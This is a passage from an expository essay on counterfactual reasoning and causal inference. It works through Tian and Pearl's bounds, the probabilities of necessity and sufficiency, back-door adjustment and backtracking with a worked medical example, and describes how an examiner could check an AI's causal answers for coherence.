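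Barbero's other reason is practical. Suppose the Swiss government tosses a coin to decide whether to declare war on Luxembourg, and the coin comes up for peace. Beckers's theory makes it true that if the government had tossed the coin, there would have been peace. Barbero warns that a government relying on such counterfactuals would conclude that tossing coins is a safe way to conduct foreign policy.

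Beckers answers a similar argument by saying that a claim about what would happen if Alice tossed the coin again is a prediction about a future toss, not a counterfactual about the toss she made. That seems right. The Swiss government needs the answer to an interventional question, and in Beckers's models, as in Barbero's, a new toss may lead to war. But people often ask "would she have recovered if she had taken it?" to decide what to give the next patient, and for that they want a fresh draw. Barbero suggests that there may be two notions of counterfactual, one philosophical and one practical.

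### Which checks survive

The choice between the two theories makes no difference to the checks in the table above. Barbero's framework has no probabilities, but we can add some to see what drawing again would do. Suppose that 200 of the 400 takers each had a 90% chance of recovering with the medicine and the other 200 each had a 30% chance, and that 180 and 60 of them recovered, 240 in total, as before. If all 400 draw again, the expected number of recoveries is still 240, so the answer to "Of those who took it, what share would have recovered if they had taken it?" is 0.60 on both theories.

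The theories disagree once the question mentions the outcome:

| Takers | If the luck stays the same | If they draw again |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The 240 who recovered | 1 | 0.75 |
| The 160 who did not | 0 | 0.375 |

The 0.75 comes from the 180 who had a 90% chance of recovery and the 60 who had a 30% chance. On a new draw, 162 of the first group and 18 of the second would recover on average, which makes 180 out of 240.

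So someone who draws again can still accept the equation when Z contains only facts from before the chance event, such as age or the severity of the illness. The equation fails for them when Z includes information about how the chance event turned out, such as the recovery itself or one of its effects, like going back to work. Beckers accepts the equation in both cases.

An examiner who asks about a patient whose outcome is already known should therefore say whether the luck stays as it was. If it does, 1 is the only coherent answer for a patient who took the medicine and recovered. If the question leaves this open, 0.75 may be a reasonable answer, but 0 never is, because even on Barbero's account the actual outcome remains possible when someone imposes a condition that already held.

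## What observed frequencies imply about interventions

Medical records show how the 400 people who took the medicine fared with it, and how the other 600 fared without it. The records only partly determine how many of the 1,000 would recover if everyone took the medicine, because they don't show how the 600 would respond to it.

To turn this into an equation, split the population into takers and non-takers:

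P(y_x) = P(x)P(y_x|x) + P(x')P(y_x|x').

By the consistency rule, P(y_x|x) equals P(y|x). The first term is therefore P(x)P(y|x), or P(x,y), the share of all patients who took the medicine and recovered:

P(y_x) = P(x,y) + P(x')P(y_x|x').

In the table of 1,000 patients, this is 0.24 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48. The equation holds however strong the confounding is, because it doesn't depend on why people took the medicine. It assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery, as it might with a vaccine.

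### Limits on the interventional answer

Someone who has only the records doesn't know P(y_x|x'), but it must lie between 0 and 1. If none of the non-takers would recover with the medicine, P(y_x) is P(x,y). If all of them would, it is P(x,y) + P(x'), which is everyone except the people who took the medicine and did not recover. So

P(x,y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ 1 − P(x,y').

The same argument for the condition of going without the medicine gives

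P(x',y) ≤ P(y_x') ≤ 1 − P(x',y').

Tian and Pearl derive both pairs of limits. Each limit is sharp, meaning nobody can tighten it without further assumptions, because some causal model attains it. For the 1,000 patients, P(y_x) must lie between 0.24 and 0.84, and P(y_x') between 0.30 and 0.70.

Suppose an AI gives the right observational answers but says that only 20% would recover if everyone took the medicine. These answers contradict each other, because the observational answers imply that 240 people took the medicine and recovered, and at least 40 of them would have to fail to recover under the treatment they actually had.

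The check is easy to pass when few people take the treatment. The gap between the limits on P(y_x) equals the share of non-takers, so if only 1% of patients took the medicine, almost any answer would be allowed. The limits also never show whether a treatment does more good than harm. Subtracting the limits on P(y_x') from those on P(y_x) puts the average effect, P(y_x) − P(y_x'), between −0.46 and 0.54 here. This range always has width 1, because the two gaps add up to 1, and it always includes zero. An AI can therefore say that the medicine helps, harms or has no effect on average without contradicting any of its observational answers.

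### From the trial result to the non-takers

If the interventional answer is known as well, perhaps from a randomised trial, only one term in the equation is still unknown. Rearranging gives

P(y_x|x') = (P(y_x) − P(x,y)) / P(x') = (0.48 − 0.24)/0.60 = 0.40.

So 40% of the people who did not take the medicine would have recovered if they had. This is a counterfactual answer, and answers from the two lower rungs fix it exactly. People often confuse it with two others:

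| Question | People concerned | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who took the medicine, what share recovered? | 400 takers | P(y\|x) = 0.60 |
| What share would recover if everyone took it? | All 1,000 | P(y_x) = 0.48 |
| Of those who did not take it, what share would have recovered if they had? | 600 non-takers | P(y_x\|x') = 0.40 |

The middle figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the sizes of the groups, so it cannot lie outside their range. An AI that answers 0.60, 0.48 and 0.48 is incoherent, because the first and third answers imply 0.24 + 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.528 for the whole population, not 0.48.

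The difference can matter a good deal to a patient. Tian and Pearl invent a Mr. B, who has survived an illness without a certain painkiller and wonders whether to start taking it. In the records, which cover equal numbers of users and non-users, 0.2% of users died. In a trial, 1.6% of those given the drug died. Neither figure is Mr. B's risk. Applied to deaths instead of recoveries, the equation gives (0.016 − 0.001)/0.5 = 0.03, so 3% of non-users would have died if they had taken the drug, fifteen times the rate among users. Once we also account for Mr. B's survival, the data only bound his risk between 0.2% and 3.1%.

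### A counterfactual that data can settle

Lower-rung answers rarely determine a counterfactual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that for almost all structural causal models, the answers on one rung do not fully determine those on higher rungs. Their theorem is about each rung as a whole, so lower-rung answers can still determine individual counterfactuals such as P(y_x|x').

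*Personalized Decision Making* (2022), by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, gives an example in which records reveal a difference between women and men that a trial alone does not. In the trial, 49% of each sex recover with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug, but 19% of all women take it and recover, compared with 49% of all men. For the women who avoid the drug, the equation gives (0.49 − 0.19)/0.30 = 1, so all of them would have recovered with it. For the men who avoid it, the equation gives (0.49 − 0.49)/0.30 = 0, so none of them would have.

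Even critics of counterfactuals accept the calculation. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Mueller and Pearl's approach to treatment "dangerously misguided", yet they prove the same equation without using potential outcomes. They introduce a variable for the treatment that a patient or doctor would choose if free to. P(y_x|x') then becomes the recovery rate among people who would have declined the medicine but receive it anyway. The proof assumes that imposing a treatment doesn't change what people would have chosen, and that people who would have chosen the medicine do equally well if it is imposed on them. The second assumption is a version of the consistency rule for groups instead of individuals.

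On this reading, the number describes something a doctor could act on. In the example, 70% of men recover if they get the treatment they want, whether that is the drug or no drug, and none recover otherwise. A doctor who asked each man and followed his preference would see 70% recover, compared with 49% if all the men took the drug. Dawid and Senn agree that the figures imply this, but they object that real data will hardly ever meet the conditions for the calculation and that it would be better to ask the patient what he wants.

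An experiment can also measure P(y_x|x') directly, although nobody can check most counterfactual answers against outcomes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design in which the experimenter stops each person just before they act, records what they were about to do, and then assigns a treatment at random. P(y_x|x') is the recovery rate among those who were about to decline the medicine but received it. The timing matters because people change their minds, and only their final choice counts as what they would have done.

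This design doesn't work for every counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates Raghavan and Bareinboim's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an experiment can sample a counterfactual distribution only if doing so never requires two conflicting versions of the same mechanism. P(y_x|x') meets this condition because it requires each patient's intended choice once and her outcome with the medicine once. The share of people whom the medicine helps does not meet it, because it requires each patient's outcomes both with and without the medicine.

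### Three or more conditions

The exact result depends on there being only two conditions. Suppose that 300 of the 600 non-takers took a herbal remedy (h) and the other 300 took nothing (n). The equation becomes

P(y_x) = P(x,y) + P(h)P(y_x|h) + P(n)P(y_x|n),

or 0.48 = 0.24 + 0.30 × P(y_x|h) + 0.30 × P(y_x|n). It now has two unknowns. They must average 0.40, but the first could be anything from 0 to 0.80, with the second making up the difference. More trials would not help. A trial of the herbal remedy would show how people respond to the remedy, and the unknowns are about how they respond to the medicine.

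The limits can still be narrow. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives invented figures for 1,200 people, each of whom received one of four educational interventions. In the experimental data, 65% of those assigned to the first intervention had a certain outcome, which implies that 780 of the 1,200 would have had it if everyone had received that intervention. Only 67 people received the first intervention and had the outcome, so the other 713 must be among the 811 who received something else. Of those 811, 520 received the fourth intervention. Even if the remaining 291 would all have had the outcome under the first intervention, at least 422 of the 520 would have too. The counterfactual probability that someone who received the fourth intervention would have had the outcome under the first is therefore at least 0.81.

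An exact answer with more than two conditions requires some knowledge of the causes. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) shows which causal diagrams provide enough. The simplest case uses the back-door formula.

### The back-door formula

Suppose the illness has two strains, A and B, and the medicine works against only one of them. The same 1,000 patients might divide like this:

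| Strain | Patients | Took it | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 | 200 | 170 (0.85) | 60 | 3 (0.05) |
| B | 740 | 200 | 70 (0.35) | 540 | 297 (0.55) |

Half the takers have strain A, but only a tenth of the non-takers do, perhaps because doctors can often recognise it. If the strain is the only reason why takers and non-takers would respond differently, then non-takers with strain A would have recovered at the same rate on the medicine as the takers with strain A, and likewise for strain B. We can then apply each strain's rate to everyone who has it:

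P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(z)P(y|x,z) = 0.26 × 0.85 + 0.74 × 0.35 = 0.48.

Here z is the strain, and Σ_z sums over its values. We have now computed the interventional answer from the records, without a trial.

The formula is named after back-door paths in causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect. A back-door path connects the medicine to recovery and begins with an arrow pointing into the medicine, as in medicine ← strain → recovery. Z must block every such path, and the medicine must not affect Z. A patient's temperature a week later would be a bad choice for Z, because the medicine may work by lowering it. Some people with each strain must have taken the medicine, since otherwise there is no rate to apply.

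Shpitser and Pearl show that the same condition gives the counterfactual answer for non-takers, whatever the number of treatments. One uses the mix of strains among the non-takers instead of the mix in the whole population:

P(y_x|x') = Σ_z P(z|x')P(y|x,z) = 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.40.

With the takers' mix, half with each strain, the result is 0.60. So the three numbers that people confuse all come from the same two recovery rates, 0.85 and 0.35, and differ only in the proportion of patients with each strain.

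An examiner can compare an AI's interventional answer with the one the back-door formula gives when applied to the AI's observational answers, as Potash did with seven language models. Unlike the equation for takers and non-takers, the back-door formula doesn't hold in every causal model. An AI that answers 0.44 instead of 0.48 may believe that something besides the strain, such as age, affects both who takes the medicine and who recovers. The AI has contradicted itself only if the question rules out such a factor or the AI has agreed that there is none.

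### When "had he taken it" suggests a different patient

Suppose a man did not take the medicine, and we want to know whether he would have recovered if he had. Someone might reason that people who take it are much more likely to have strain A than people who don't, so if he had taken it, he would probably have had strain A and therefore would probably have recovered. This is called backtracking, because the reasoning goes from the supposed action back to its causes.

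von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a formal account of it. Pearl's procedure keeps the man's background factors and replaces an equation. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background factors, so that he takes the medicine of his own accord. Small changes usually count as more likely than large ones, but the answer depends on which factor changes. If the man had strain B and would have taken the medicine had he lived nearer a pharmacy, his chance of recovery with it is still 0.35. If what changes is his strain, it is 0.85.

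Von Kügelgen and colleagues also consider the extreme reading, in which the imagined case does not depend on what actually happened. The man is then treated as a typical taker, and the answer is P(y|x) = 0.60. An AI that reads the question this way for all the non-takers, and also says that 48% would recover if everyone took the medicine, violates the equation, because 0.24 + 0.60 × 0.60 is 0.60, not 0.48. The earlier check, on the share of takers who would have recovered if they had taken the medicine, would miss this error because that share is 0.60 on either reading.

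Backtracking can be legitimate. It suits diagnosis, which asks what must have been different for something else to have happened, and some historians use it. Even Lewis's theory allows it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that the closest world in which the antecedent holds may have a different past, unless the structure of worlds matches a causal model closely enough to rule this out. Psychologists have found that people use both backtracking and non-backtracking readings. In a 2013 study by Gerstenberg and colleagues, quoted by von Kügelgen and colleagues, people backtracked more when asked about the causes of the supposed event, while most did not when asked directly about its effects.

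The examiner should therefore ask about effects and rule out the other reading: "Suppose these 600 people had taken the medicine, with the same strain of the illness and everything else about them unchanged up to that point. What fraction would have recovered?" If the AI's answer falls from 0.60 to 0.40, its first answer was to a different question. If it stays at 0.60, it conflicts with the AI's answer of 0.48, and the AI must give up one of the two.

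### Answers about different populations

Every term in the equation must describe the same people. In practice, P(x,y) often comes from hospital records and P(y_x) from a trial, and the patients in a trial are rarely typical. Dawid and Senn give the example of the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed markedly at the outset, and even those who received lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. The patients in a trial and those in hospital records will usually differ more than these two groups did.

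If a trial's recovery rate falls outside the limits by more than chance or sampling bias could explain, Dawid and Senn take this as evidence that one of the assumptions is false. Tian and Pearl propose a stricter version of this test for treatments known never to prevent the outcome.

But a trial can recruit the wrong patients and still give a result within the limits. If it enrols only people with strain B, it finds that 35% recover with the medicine, which is well inside the limits. Anyone who puts this figure into the equation will conclude that (0.35 − 0.24)/0.60, or about 18%, of the non-takers would have recovered with the medicine, when the true figure is 40%. If the trial enrols only people with strain A, it finds 85%, and the error is detectable because this is just above the upper limit of 0.84.

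An AI that has learned about a medicine from both trial reports and hospital statistics can make the same mistake. It may answer that 24% of patients took the medicine and recovered, but that only 20% would recover if everyone took it. The first answer may describe one hospital's patients and the second a trial's volunteers, in which case both could be accurate. The examiner can check by asking again and naming the same population in both questions, for example "these 1,000 patients". If the AI still answers 0.24 and 0.20, a difference in populations can no longer explain the inconsistency.

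## Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Records and a trial together show that 240 of the 600 non-takers would have recovered with the medicine. The records also show that 300 of the 600 recovered without it. Nobody knows how many patients are in both groups. We can say that the medicine made the difference to a patient, or would have, only if we know both of her potential outcomes. Pearl (1999) defines three probabilities for such claims in *Probabilities of Causation: Three Counterfactual Interpretations and Their Identification*.

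- The probability of necessity is PN = P(y'_x'|x,y). Among people who took the medicine and recovered, it is the share who would not have recovered without it.
- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(y_x|x',y'). Among people who did not take the medicine and did not recover, it is the share who would have recovered with it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(y_x,y'_x'). It is the share of all people who recover with the medicine and not without it, which is the helped type.

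Of the 1,000 people in the population, 240 took the medicine and recovered. The medicine helped 160 of them, and the other 80 would have recovered without it, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 160/240, or 0.667. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the 0.20 already worked out for the non-takers who did not recover. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the total for the "helped" row, 0.22.

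Which probability to use depends on what is already known. A court that knows a patient took a drug and died needs PN. A health official asking what a chemical would do to healthy people who have not yet been exposed to it needs PS. PNS applies when neither the person's exposure nor the outcome is known.

PN can be 0 while PS is 1. In one of Pearl's examples, two perfect marksmen shoot a prisoner if a court orders it, which happens half the time. PN for the first marksman's shot is 0, because the second marksman would have killed the prisoner anyway. PS is 1, because on a day without an order, the first marksman's shot alone would have killed him. Another of Pearl's examples explains why people blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen. Both have a PN of 1. But if oxygen is present 99% of the time and somebody independently strikes a match 1% of the time, PS is 0.99 for the match and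 0.01 for the oxygen.

The wording of the question matters. "Of those who recovered, what share would not have recovered without the medicine?" sounds like PN but leaves out the condition that they took it. The answer is 160 out of 540, or 0.30, because the 540 includes 300 people who recovered without taking the medicine.

People also confuse these probabilities with two common summaries of a trial:

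| Measure | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PN | Of the 240 who took it and recovered, what share needed it? | 0.667 |
| PS | Of the 300 who did not take it and did not recover, what share would it have cured? | 0.20 |
| PNS | Of all 1,000, what share recover with it and only with it? | 0.22 |
| Risk difference | How much higher is the recovery rate if everyone takes it than if nobody does? | 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06 |
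| Relative risk | How many times higher is it? | 0.48/0.42 = 1.14 |

The risk difference is the share of patients helped minus the share hurt, so it equals PNS only if the medicine hurts nobody. The relative risk isn't a share of any group. Both are interventional answers, and neither takes account of what happened to a particular patient.

### An equation for the three answers

PN, PS and PNS satisfy one equation in every causal model:

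PNS = P(x,y)PN + P(x',y')PS.

The proof uses only the consistency rule. Anyone of the helped type who took the medicine recovered, because that is her outcome with it. The helped takers are therefore exactly the people who took it, recovered, and would not have recovered without it, and they make up a share P(x,y)PN of the population. Anyone of the helped type who did not take the medicine did not recover, so the helped non-takers make up a share P(x',y')PS. These two groups include everyone of the helped type and do not overlap, so their shares add up to PNS. The values in the table give 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22.

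An examiner can ask an AI for PN, PS and PNS, take P(x,y) and P(x',y') from its observational answers, and check whether the two sides of the equation match. They must be equal apart from rounding. The check needs no trial and no assumption about confounding. An AI that answers 0.667, 0.20 and 0.13 has probably multiplied PN by PS to get PNS, and one that answers 0.43 for PNS has probably averaged them.

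Averaging fails because the weights, 0.24 and 0.30, add up to 0.54, not 1. The remaining people either took the medicine and did not recover or recovered without it, so none of them can be of the helped type. PNS can therefore be smaller than both PN and PS. Pearl's example is a bet on a fair coin. If you bet on heads and win, betting on tails would have lost, so PN is 1. If you bet on tails and lose, betting on heads would have won, so PS is also 1. But PNS is the probability that a bet on heads would win and a bet on tails would lose, which is 1/2 because it requires the coin to land heads.

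An AI can get PN and PS wrong and still satisfy the equation if it correctly calculates PNS from them. To detect such errors, the examiner needs bounds on PN and PS themselves.

### Deriving the limits

Suppose 70 people out of 100 own a bicycle and 60 own a car. At most 60 can own both, and at least 30 must, since 70 and 60 make 130 and there are only 100 people. In general, the overlap of two groups is at most the size of the smaller one and at least the amount by which their sizes together exceed the total (or zero, if they don't exceed it). These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. In *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, Deja (2026) describes how they apply when an experiment shows how common each potential outcome is but not how often the two occur together.

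We can apply the rule separately to people who took the medicine and people who did not. The observational and interventional answers determine both recovery rates in each group, as the previous section showed.

Of the 400 takers, 240 recovered with the medicine. Without it, 30% of the 400 would have recovered, which is 120, so 280 would not. The medicine helped the takers who are in both the 240 and the 280. There are at least 240 + 280 − 400 = 120 of them and at most 240. PN is their number divided by the 240 takers who recovered, so it is between 0.5 and 1.

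Of the 600 non-takers, 240 would have recovered with the medicine, and 300 did not recover without it. These groups total 540, fewer than 600, so they need not overlap, and they can share at most 240 people. Dividing the overlap by the 300 who did not recover puts PS between 0 and 0.8.

Adding the two groups together, the medicine helps at least 120 people and at most 480, so PNS lies between 0.12 and 0.48.

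The limits are sharp, because for each one there is a population that reaches it:

| | Always recovers | Helped | Hurt | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takers, fewest helped | 120 | 120 | 0 | 160 |
| Takers, most helped | 0 | 240 | 120 | 40 |
| Non-takers, fewest helped | 240 | 0 | 60 | 300 |
| Non-takers, most helped | 0 | 240 | 300 | 60 |

Either row for the takers can go with either row for the non-takers, and all four combinations produce the same medical records and trial results as the original table. Within a group, you can turn one row into the other by repeatedly replacing a helped patient and a hurt patient with one who always recovers and one who never does. Each replacement leaves both recovery rates unchanged. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation through the Causal Marginal Problem* (Sani, Mastakouri and Janzing, 2023) expresses this as a single free parameter, whose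 range gives the limits on PNS when there is no confounding. With confounding there are two free parameters, one for takers and one for non-takers.

### The same derivation in symbols

The share of the population who took the medicine and recovered is P(x,y). The share who took it and would not have recovered without it is P(y'_x') − P(x',y'), which is everyone who would fail to recover without it, minus the non-takers who did fail. The takers as a whole are P(x). By the overlap rule, the share of helped takers is at most the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y'_x') − P(x',y'). It is at least

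P(x,y) + P(y'_x') − P(x',y') − P(x),

or zero if that is negative. Since P(x) − P(x,y) is P(x,y'), and P(x,y') + P(x',y') is P(y'), the expression reduces to P(y'_x') − P(y'), which is the same as P(y) − P(y_x'). Dividing everything by P(x,y) gives

max{0, [P(y) − P(y_x')]/P(x,y)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(y'_x') − P(x',y')]/P(x,y)}.

For the non-takers, the same steps give

max{0, [P(y_x) − P(y)]/P(x',y')} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, [P(y_x) − P(x,y)]/P(x',y')}.

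These are the formulas that Tian and Pearl published. Adding the two groups together gives the limits on PNS. The lower limit is

max{0, P(y) − P(y_x')} + max{0, P(y_x) − P(y)},

and the upper limit is

min{P(x,y), P(y'_x') − P(x',y')} + min{P(x',y'), P(y_x) − P(x,y)}.

In each sum, the first part is for the takers and the second is for the non-takers. Tian and Pearl write each limit as a single maximum or minimum of four expressions, which are the four sums made by taking one expression from each pair of braces.

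Tian and Pearl found the formulas by writing the problem as a linear program over the eight shares in the table and using a computer program to enumerate the corner solutions. They published the results without proofs, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) credits a 2019 paper by Ang Li and Judea Pearl with the first theoretical proof. Dawid and Senn, who oppose the whole approach, get the same limits by splitting patients according to the treatment they would have wanted, which is essentially the split used here.

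### What each kind of data contributes

Records alone put PNS between 0 and 0.54. The upper limit is P(x,y) + P(x',y') because, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains, only people who took the medicine and recovered, or did neither, could be of the helped type. The trial alone puts PNS between 0.06 and 0.48. Together they raise the lower limit to 0.12, because the trial averages two groups that respond differently. The medicine raises recovery by 30 percentage points among the takers and lowers it by 10 among the non-takers, so the average rise is only 6. Combining the two sources helps even more with PN and PS, since neither source alone rules out any value from 0 to 1.

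Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, give an example in which observational data help even more. In an invented vaccine trial, 53% of the vaccinated and 48% of the unvaccinated escape a virus, which puts PNS between 0.05 and 0.52. Data on people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated narrow the range to 0.33 to 0.41. Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective, since at least 33% of people would escape the virus only if vaccinated.

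A high probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is not enough to recommend the vaccine, because the share of people it harms may also be high. The share helped minus the share harmed must equal the risk difference, which is 0.05 here. So if the vaccine protects at least 33% of people, it also causes at least 28% to catch a virus they would otherwise have escaped.

### Two shortcuts for PN

Epidemiologists often estimate something like PN with the excess risk ratio, which is the rate with the exposure minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it. This equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The trial gives (0.48 − 0.42)/0.48 = 0.125, and the records give (0.60 − 0.50)/0.60 = 0.167. Both are well below the true PN of 0.667 and even the lower limit of 0.5. An AI contradicts itself if it reports either figure as PN while answering correctly on the lower rungs.

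The ratio from the trial describes all 1,000 patients, but PN concerns only the takers who recovered. The ratio from the records describes takers, but it relies on the assumption that without the medicine they would have recovered as often as the non-takers did. In fact, 50% of non-takers recovered, but only 30% of takers would have recovered without the medicine.

With the right figure, the ratio is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5, which equals the lower limit on PN. The lower limit is therefore also an excess risk ratio, calculated for the takers alone. It still understates PN in this population because it subtracts the 40 takers whom the medicine hurt from the 160 whom it helped. The next section gives the conditions under which the ordinary ratio is right.

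### The lawsuit

Tian and Pearl's best-known example is a lawsuit over the painkiller that Mr. B was considering. A Mr. A took it and died, and his side is suing the manufacturer. Here y means death. The invented figures are deaths per 1,000 people:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Records | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer points to the trial, in which the drug hardly raised the death rate. The excess risk ratio from the trial happens to be 0.125 again, and the relative risk is 1.14. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a relative risk above 2, so Mr. A's side would lose under that rule. The records favor the manufacturer even more, since users died far less often than non-users.

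Yet PN is exactly 1. The records cover 2,000 people, half of them users. If none of them had taken the drug, the trial implies that 1.4%, or 28, would have died. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug, and it killed both of the users who died. The lower limit in the formula is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

The calculation allows for any bias in the records caused by dying patients preferring or avoiding the drug, which the manufacturer might raise as an objection. Tian and Pearl infer from the figures that terminal patients avoided the drug, which is why its users looked so healthy.

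A real court should still be wary of this result, because one more or one fewer death among 1,000 people would overturn it. Suppose 15 people in the trial had died without the drug, not 14. Then 30 of the 2,000 would have died without it, two of them users. Those two might or might not be the two who died with the drug, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1. With 13 deaths the figures would contradict each other, because only 26 of the 2,000 would have died without the drug and 28 actually did. Tian and Pearl set sampling error aside and say they contrived the numbers, so the example shows what the method can do in principle but gives little evidence of how often a court could rely on it.

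### Mr. B and the future

Mr. B did not take the drug and survived, so the relevant probability for him is PS, the chance that such a person would have died with the drug. If all 2,000 people had taken it, 1.6% of them, or 32, would have died. Two of these are the users who did die, so the other 30 are non-users. If the drug would have made no difference to the 28 non-users who died anyway, it would have killed only two of the 972 who survived. If it would have saved all 28, it would have killed 30 of the survivors. PS therefore lies between 2/972 and 30/972, or 0.002 and 0.031.

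But this is a claim about the past, and Mr. B wants to know what will happen if he starts taking the drug now. To read PS as his future risk, Tian and Pearl assume that his background factors stay the same between the observation and the action. They think this is reasonable in medicine, where genes and physique change slowly, and in repairing machines. They consider it less reasonable in economics, where conditions fluctuate, and wrong in quantum physics. The equation for the outcome must also stay the same, and it must not matter that Mr. B will take the drug after careful thought rather than for the reasons earlier users had.

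The assumption is strong even in medicine. Mr. B went through an illness after the facts about him were recorded, and surviving it may have changed him. Dawid and Senn object to treating individual effects as stable. They cite a study that gave each volunteer two formulations of a drug, twice each, to see whether the difference between the formulations varied from person to person. The investigators found no evidence that it did, and the average over all the volunteers was a better guide to each one than his or her own results.

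PS can be tested, at least as a prediction. In a footnote, Tian and Pearl describe taking a random sample of people like Mr. B, putting them on the drug for a while, and counting the survivors. If 5% died, and chance couldn't explain why that was above the limits, then the trial, the records or the assumption of constancy would have to be wrong. If 2% died, Mr. B would know his risk of dying on the drug. But the result would apply to what would have happened to him in the past only if nothing relevant had changed since, which the experiment can't show.

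This does not mean that one should choose whom to treat by PS or PNS. Deja recounts an example in which a health authority wants to give a scarce vaccine first to the people most likely to survive only if vaccinated. A trial puts PNS between 20% and 57% for older patients and between 10% and 55% for younger ones. Observational data can narrow these ranges to 20–40% for older patients and 40–55% for younger ones, which puts the younger patients first.

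But the lower limits from the trial, 20% and 10%, are also the risk differences. A hundred doses save a net 20 lives among the old and 10 among the young, so by choosing the young, the authority would save half as many lives per dose. Someone especially concerned about harming patients has even less reason to choose the young, because these figures imply that the vaccine kills at least 30% of them.

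Dawid and Senn show that, when doses are limited, ranking patients by their risk difference gives the most recoveries. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, likewise warn that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactuals will in general lead to more deaths. They add that the choice of what to value remains subjective, which seems fair. The share of patients harmed by treatment does matter if one thinks killing a patient is worse than letting one die, but that moral view doesn't come from PNS.

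### Can anyone test a claim about both outcomes?

The drug manufacturer also argues that speculating about whether dead patients would have lived is mere metaphysics. Pearl cites Philip Dawid alongside this argument in his 1999 version of the case. Dawid states his objection more carefully in the abstract of *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), writing that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check the assumptions people make about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. The statistician Glenn Shafer also counts himself among those who reject counterfactuals as a foundation, in *Comments on "Estimating Causal Effects" by Maldonado and Greenland* (2001).

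The objection is strongest against joint claims such as PNS, because a doctor sees only one of a patient's two outcomes. If one expert says that PN is 0.6 and another says 0.9, more data of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, because the swaps among the takers described earlier change PN without changing any hospital record or trial result.

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, call a counterfactual testable if one can work out its probability from experiments, and defenders of counterfactuals accept that PNS fails this standard without added assumptions. Pearl illustrates the problem with a coin bet. An honest bookmaker pays out when your bet matches the coin, while a dishonest one ignores your bet and pays out whenever the coin lands heads. With either bookmaker, you win half the time whichever way you bet, but PN and PS are 1 with the honest one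 and 0 with the dishonest one.

Pearl replies that the difference between the bookmakers is real and discoverable. The gambler can't see the coin, but an inspector could. A gambler could also cheat by installing a transmitter to report how the coin fell, and his scheme would make money only if the bookmaker is honest. Pearl also compares counterfactuals with Ohm's law. "If the current had been twice as large, the voltage would have been twice as large" describes an experiment nobody did, but it implies a prediction that anyone can check on the same resistor tomorrow. On his account, a counterfactual has predictive value if the hidden factors persist until the next trial or if somebody can observe them in time.

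This is a good answer for resistors and for some patients, such as a woman with chronic headaches who can take a pill for some of them and not for others. It doesn't help with Mr. A, whose death can't be repeated, unless investigators can identify whatever made him vulnerable. If pure chance decided his case, there may have been nothing to identify. Pearl concedes that a model that gives each person only a probability of each outcome doesn't determine a unique PN. Wu and Wang explicitly assume that each person's potential outcomes are fixed, mainly as a working device.

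Beckers, whose theory does without that assumption, argues that if a model includes every cause, the potential outcomes must be independent, because only chance is left. Suppose recovery depended only on the medicine, chance, and whatever distinguishes takers from non-takers. Then a taker who recovered would have had the same 30% chance of recovering without the medicine as any other taker, and PN would be 0.70. This replaces an untestable assumption with one that could be refuted by finding another factor, such as age, that predicts recovery among the takers. However, few medical researchers would claim to have listed every cause of recovery.

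The objection largely doesn't apply to the limits themselves, because they allow for any dependence between the two potential outcomes, as Dawid and Senn acknowledge. So records and a trial can refute some claims about PN. For anyone who accepts the question, ordinary data about who recovered rule out an answer of 0.125 for the medicine. Dawid is right that such data can't decide between values from 0.5 to 1.

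An examiner should therefore accept both 0.6 and 0.9 as answers, provided that the AI's PNS fits its PN and PS. The examiner should also accept "at least one half" in place of a single number, since that is all the records and the trial support.

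## How further assumptions change the bounds

For the population of 1,000, the medical records and a trial are consistent with any probability of necessity (PN) from 0.5 to 1. An AI that answers questions about the medicine often adds remarks such as "there is no confounding" or "it never hurts anyone". Each remark rules out some of the tables that fit the numbers, so adding it can make a coherent set of answers incoherent.

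### "There is no confounding"

Tian and Pearl call a treatment exogenous if P(y_x) = P(y|x) and P(y_x') = P(y|x'). An AI that says there is no confounding must therefore give interventional answers equal to its observational ones. If it says that 60% of people who take the medicine recover and 50% of those who don't, it must also say that 60% would recover if everyone took it and 50% if nobody did. The true interventional answers are 48% and 42%, so the claim of no confounding is false.

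Suppose the AI does answer 0.60 and 0.50. Tian and Pearl's Theorem 1 then gives

max{0, P(y|x) − P(y|x')} ≤ PNS ≤ min{P(y|x), P(y'|x')}.

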